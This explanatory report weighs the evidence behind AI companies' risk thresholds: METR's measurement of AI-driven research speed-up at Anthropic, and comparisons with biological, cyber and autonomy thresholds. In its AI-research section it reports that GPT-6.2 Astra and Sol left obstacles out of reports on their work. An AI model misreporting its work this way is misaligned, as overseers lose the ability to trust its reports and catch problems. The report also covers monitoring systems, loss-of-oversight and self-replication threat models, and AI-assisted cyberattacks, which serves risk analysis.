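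Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. If AI has made the laboratory about 1.7 times as fast, the staff estimate overstates the effect on the laboratory by a factor of about seven.

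METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of a major one that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the assessment about how the possible bottlenecks worked. The finding weakens the case that a shortage of chips will soon stop the acceleration, but it covers only a year, which is a short period for testing that argument.

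### Whether Anthropic really sped up

Anthropic and METR produced several estimates of the acceleration in the autumn of 2026, and some of them differ a good deal:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from AECI scores including unreleased models | 1.9 |
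| METR, across alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 in the first three rows does not show that the pace increased between September and November. Mowshowitz reports the Opus 5.5 figure as a minimum, and METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of those models between July and October.

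Anthropic's newer, unreleased models make it much less likely that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue for a single jump from the public models alone, and Anthropic's own figures from the spring are consistent with this. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a straight line through the company's earlier leading models, which is about five months of progress, but Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only one point above the line. Because the case for acceleration depends on the internal models, nobody outside Anthropic could have detected it from released models alone.

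Before METR's study, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might simply have caught up, because its scores on the Epoch index had lagged behind other companies' scores. The 1.4 in the table gives this some support. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

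If the earlier scores were too low, the estimate could be much too high, because the same error makes the old rate look slower and the new rate look faster. A rise of 14 points a year before October 2025 and 26.6 points in the year after gives the factor of 1.9. If the October 2025 score was five points too low, the gain over the preceding 19 months becomes 27 points instead of 22, or about 17 a year, and the gain since then falls to 21.6. The factor drops to about 1.3, which removes most of the acceleration, even though five points is only about four months of progress at the old rate.

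The index also covers tasks that a computer or a language model can mark, and METR acknowledges that progress on messier work may have been slower. METR also says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case a return to normal growth would look like an acceleration. All three problems would make 1.9 too high. METR considered them and still settled on about two, so its conclusion must rest partly on other evidence.

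METR does not seem to have been trying to find this result. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, Mowshowitz writes, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely and a doubling plausible, but it cannot rule out a speed-up as low as 1.3 times.

### Whether AI caused it

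A company that buys chips faster will also improve its models faster, even without help from AI. Steady growth in training compute, such as tripling it every year, supports a steady rate of progress. Compute can explain an acceleration only if its growth speeds up, say to fivefold a year. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures and found no such change, and it says it is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute may still have grown at a steady rate.

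The statement covers only training compute, the computing power used to build the models. A laboratory also spends heavily on staff, data and experiments that never lead to a product. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who trace much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs but don't settle how large a part AI played. METR could be right about training compute and the economists right about spending in general, in which case AI's share would be smaller than 80%.

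METR reviewed headcount as well as compute. But the 80% figure is a guess that METR calls substantially uncertain, because it had ruled out only one cause and relied on judgment for the rest. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since then.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, by contrast, attributed only the smaller part of his company's acceleration to automation. The two companies may really differ, perhaps because OpenAI bought more chips or Anthropic made better use of its models. But Pachocki and METR both lacked a comparison group, since no laboratory went through 2026 with the same staff and chips but no AI. A company could create a partial comparison by giving some teams its newest model a few months later than others and recording what each team achieved.

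METR studied only Anthropic, so its result does not necessarily apply to other companies. When METR added other developers' models to the analysis, the acceleration was smaller. A developer with weaker models or fewer programmers would presumably gain less from AI, and one whose researchers are already waiting for chips might gain hardly anything.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study, and used that right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public can see the benchmark analysis, which has the weaknesses described above, but has to trust METR about much of the rest.

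Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that fully explaining the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risk. This concern is reasonable for methods but applies much less to totals, such as how many of the company's research projects finished on time, which would let outsiders check the conclusion without learning how to reproduce the speed-up.

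Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that the real case is stronger than the one METR could publish. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together.

Another limit of the arrangement is that METR depends on the companies for access, even though donations pay for its work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position might want investors to hear that its research is speeding up. That incentive is a reason to want the data published, but not evidence that anyone distorted them. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and it did both. Naam thinks Anthropic should go further and publish task data as detailed as OpenAI's.

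### How close the companies are to their thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year, so an estimated speed-up of about two times puts the company very close to it. In the public version of its August risk report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

Brinsa describes a less certain private version, which METR read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, but readers would have thought Anthropic was further from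 the threshold than its own staff did.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main study, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further when writing about her colleagues' study. On her reading of it and of Anthropic's policy, the company had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

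Whether she is right depends on two details, one of which is the baseline. METR compared the present with March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's baseline is the average for 2018–2024, so the two periods overlap by less than a year. If progress in METR's period was 25% faster than Anthropic's baseline, an acceleration of 1.6 on METR's scale would be a doubling on Anthropic's. METR's time horizons did grow faster after 2023 than before, which suggests an adjustment in this direction, although progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow in those years.

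The other detail is whether to count all of the acceleration or only the part AI caused. Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI was speeding up its research, and on that reading the relevant figure from METR's study is about 1.7, not 1.9. A company could choose the baseline and reading that gave the lower number to avoid reporting a crossing, or those that gave the higher number to be careful.

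The threshold mainly requires Anthropic to discuss the matter in its risk reports, so the answer has few automatic consequences. On the day METR published its study, McCandlish promised such a discussion, including Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and of where it stands relative to its policy. Later in November, Naam described Anthropic as saying it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress.

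In its system card of 17 November, OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached an AI research threshold, rating it High for self-improvement. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI called Astra the first such model it was releasing outside the company, so an unreleased model may have reached the threshold earlier.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), before using Astra more widely in its own work, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a system called Control Room, which monitors models and can stop them. The steps go beyond what that rating requires, but Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity may have prompted them.

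OpenAI determined from skill tests that a model has the skills of a useful research engineer, but this did not establish how much faster the company works. METR's study of Anthropic estimated how much faster that company works and found that AI still could not do the most important parts of the work alone. A company could pass a threshold for skill long before one for speed, or the reverse. It would help a great deal if OpenAI published an estimate of its speedup with an error range and Anthropic published success rates on real tasks.

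### The objection's four claims after these measurements

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that the path to harm is conjecture. A year earlier, the belief that AI would speed up research as a whole was based on models, surveys and the judgement of people in the field. Outsiders have now measured the speed-up inside a leading company, with an error range that lies above 1. That measurement covers only one step of the path. Evidence for the next step, in which people lose the ability to oversee faster research, is scattered. For example, when reporting on their work, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met. OpenAI says it is investigating why. A supervisor who relies on such reports will miss problems whether research is fast or slow.

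The complaint that tests do not measure the capabilities in the thresholds now applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Anthropic's threshold is defined by a pace of progress, and METR measured something close to that, though with a benchmark index and private data. OpenAI still uses tests of skill to judge how much a model helps its researchers.

The measurements give mixed evidence on whether the levels are arbitrary. The confidence interval for Anthropic's speedup runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so even the best-informed outsiders cannot tell whether it is above or below twofold, though they can tell that it is nowhere near tenfold. That is more precision than critics might have expected. But METR also judged that the July models posed little catastrophic risk even though they had plausibly crossed the twofold line. An early warning should work this way, but it means that the danger does not start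 at twofold, and nobody has yet used the data to find where it does.

No one has reported a catastrophe from the acceleration at Anthropic. The absence of one is weak evidence against the threshold because, according to METR's assessment, a company moving at this pace with people still directing the work should not expect a catastrophe. The doubling gives Anthropic a chance to recheck past work, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose, by comparing the number of serious errors its reviewers missed before October 2025 with the number they missed in the year after.

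## Whether biological and cyber thresholds rest on better evidence

Critics who call autonomy and AI research thresholds theoretical often imply that the thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattack are better founded. To check this, we can ask the same four questions about each area:

- Has harm of this kind happened before?
- Do we know a causal path from the capability to the harm?
- Has anyone tested the capability directly?
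- Has anyone measured what AI has changed in the world?

### Biology before 2026

The last step of the biological threat model needs little theory, because diseases have killed enormous numbers of people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. Deliberate attacks are very rare and have killed far fewer people. Specialists often cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Sarin is a nerve gas, so even this standard example is a chemical attack. The anthrax attacks of 2001 were biological, but no terrorist has killed thousands of people with a pathogen.

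These cases still give analysts a reference class. They show that some people want to carry out such attacks, and Transformer notes that those people rarely have the expertise and resources to succeed. AI would make attacks more likely if it supplied the missing expertise. This causal path is specific, and researchers can test its main step by giving novices an AI model and watching them work.

Developers strengthened their safeguards before anyone had run a large test of this kind. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. The evidence came largely from written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.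 Few studies had put people in a laboratory, and those that had were very small or short.

### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the first large trial. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

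Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI may still have helped. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

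The result was nevertheless much weaker than experts and experienced forecasters had expected. They had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the sequence. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot teaches poorly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice was also to blame. It rechecked the participants' notebooks for a task in which people first had to choose the right DNA fragments and then assemble them by hand. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded. The notebooks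 showed that only 29 had used the right fragments and method, so the success rate for the manual work could have been as high as 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more benefit, although nobody appears to have published one. In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection released a study of how well its Beam model helped novices write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model, and concludes that neither gives novices material help. The sample was small, one result was a significant outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models also doesn't by itself show how much either adds to an internet search.

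AI helps far more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026), every AI agent tested beat the median expert at three computer-based tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. A robot running code from one of these agents then assembled DNA correctly. Automation could eventually remove some of the manual work at which novices fail, but an attacker would still need the equipment and materials.

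The trial also leaves out more skilled attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Several frameworks have a higher threshold for help to experts. Such help is harder to test, according to the METR post, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

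Developers also haven't agreed on how much help is too much. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) finds that six companies' frameworks set nearly the same threshold, which a model crosses if it "significantly" helps people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. But the companies don't define "significantly", and some use a different word. They also measure the help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic's policy at the time used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon used whatever else was publicly available. If a new trial put the benefit at exactly 1.4 times, these frameworks would not determine whether the model had crossed the threshold. The criticism that the levels are arbitrary therefore applies about as much to biology as to AI research.

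### Cyberattack

Cyberattacks happen constantly, and attackers already use AI in them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes two cases that Anthropic investigated. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations within a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group whose targets included government agencies and technology companies. Anthropic found that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, moving through networks and extracting data.

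The first case resembles the biological threat model, since a person with little skill did something that used to require a lot of it. The second shows that AI can do most of the work of a serious operation. However, the 80–90% figure doesn't show how much more the attackers achieved with AI, a weakness it shares with figures for how much of a company's code AI writes. State-sponsored groups ran espionage campaigns long before they had AI. Both accounts also come from Anthropic's investigators.

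Models have improved quickly on tests of this capability. In a UK AI Security Institute test, models attempt a full attack on a simulated network. A model first completed it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, but even the low figure would be useful to an attacker who can try again. The simulated network is only as hard to attack as its builders made it, so the test is less certain evidence of how a model would perform against a well-defended company.

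OpenAI's Critical threshold is more demanding than this test. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had this capability. This judgement was preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, but OpenAI had already paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It designated Astra Critical on 1 September.

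The designation is a company's judgement of what its model can do, not a measurement of damage. The same skill lets defenders find and repair flaws, which is why OpenAI wants them to have such models before attackers do. Whether Astra makes the world's computers less secure depends on who gets access and how fast organisations fix the flaws it finds, so it can't be determined from tests of the model alone.

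*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises cyber thresholds on much the same grounds as sceptics criticise autonomy thresholds. It finds that many rely on benchmarks or narrow scenarios, are "weakly connected to empirical evidence" and lack a specific threat model. It proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of the conditions that link a model's abilities to a harm, with a probability attached to each. Analysts update the probabilities as test results and reports of real attacks come in. The paper demonstrates the method on phishing, for which there is plenty of evidence. Analysts building such a network for AI research would have good data for the first few conditions but would have to guess at the last.

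### The four areas side by side

| Area | Past harm of the same kind | Known causal path | Direct test of the capability | Measured effect in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A few attacks, none known to have used AI | Yes, but the size of AI's contribution is uncertain | One large laboratory trial, with mid-2025 models and no significant difference | None |
| Cyberattack | Frequent | Yes, and attackers have followed it with AI's help | A complete simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts | Real attacks in which AI did much of the work; added damage unknown |
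| Autonomous replication | None | Up to a working copy; the path from there to mass harm is conjecture | Whole sequence completed against weak targets | None; agents have broken into outside systems but not spread |
| AI research | None | Up to faster research; the loss of oversight is assumed | Tests of research skill | Progress about twice as fast at one company |

Autonomy and AI research thresholds are the most theoretical when judged by past harm. No AI system has spread beyond people's ability to remove it, and no laboratory is known to have lost control of its research because the work went too fast. Researchers who study biological or cyber risk can start with real attacks and ask what would happen if more people could carry them out, but there are no comparable incidents to start with for autonomy or AI research.

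Biological and cyber thresholds have a smaller advantage in evidence than they appear to. No known cyberattack has done as much harm as OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires, so analysts have to extrapolate from smaller attacks. In biology, they have to extrapolate from natural epidemics to deliberate ones. Because these extrapolations start from real events, they are still much safer than predictions about a kind of event that has never happened at any size.

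The evidence from measured effects is not better for biology than for AI research. METR's confidence interval for the acceleration at Anthropic excludes the possibility of no effect, while the biology trial's interval includes it. METR also studied current models at a real company, whereas the trial tested models that are now more than a year old on simplified tasks.

The trial is better evidence in one respect, because Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two groups, so any real difference between them would have been due to AI. The acceleration is better measured than biological uplift, but AI's share of it is less certain because METR had no comparison group.

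There is strong evidence that biological harm can happen, but weak evidence that AI contributes to it. For AI research, the evidence that AI has an effect is fairly strong, but the evidence that this effect leads to harm is weak. Sceptics who accept biological thresholds because epidemics and terrorist attacks are real are relying on evidence of harm, which is weak for AI research thresholds. Sceptics who demand proof that AI has changed something should doubt the biological thresholds more than the AI research ones, yet few people want to abolish the biological thresholds.

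Cyber is the only area with substantial evidence on both what models can do and how much harm attacks cause, but nobody has measured how much additional damage AI causes. Researchers could measure it by comparing losses from attacks before and after a capable model becomes available, although defenders' use of the same models would complicate the comparison.

Researchers have no acceptable way to collect that evidence for biology, because it would require attacks. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. The Irish Times reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants using several chatbots for purposes that included designing explosive devices. This makes it more plausible that a violent group would ask AI about pathogens, but does not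 show whether the answers would be good enough.

In both areas, developers have therefore acted on fairly weak evidence of capability. OpenAI tightened security around Astra when it could not rule out a Critical capability, as the companies had done for biology the year before. The METR post defends acting this early because safeguards take months to build. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. A developer that waited for a trial to find a danger would start building its safeguards too late.

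The post accepts that developers can sometimes release a model before a trial has finished. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, and misuse in the meantime is unlikely, the developer can tighten the safeguards if the trial finds a problem. That works for many biological and cyber risks, but it would not work for a model that had already copied itself onto other people's machines, or for a company whose staff could no longer tell whether its research systems were following instructions.
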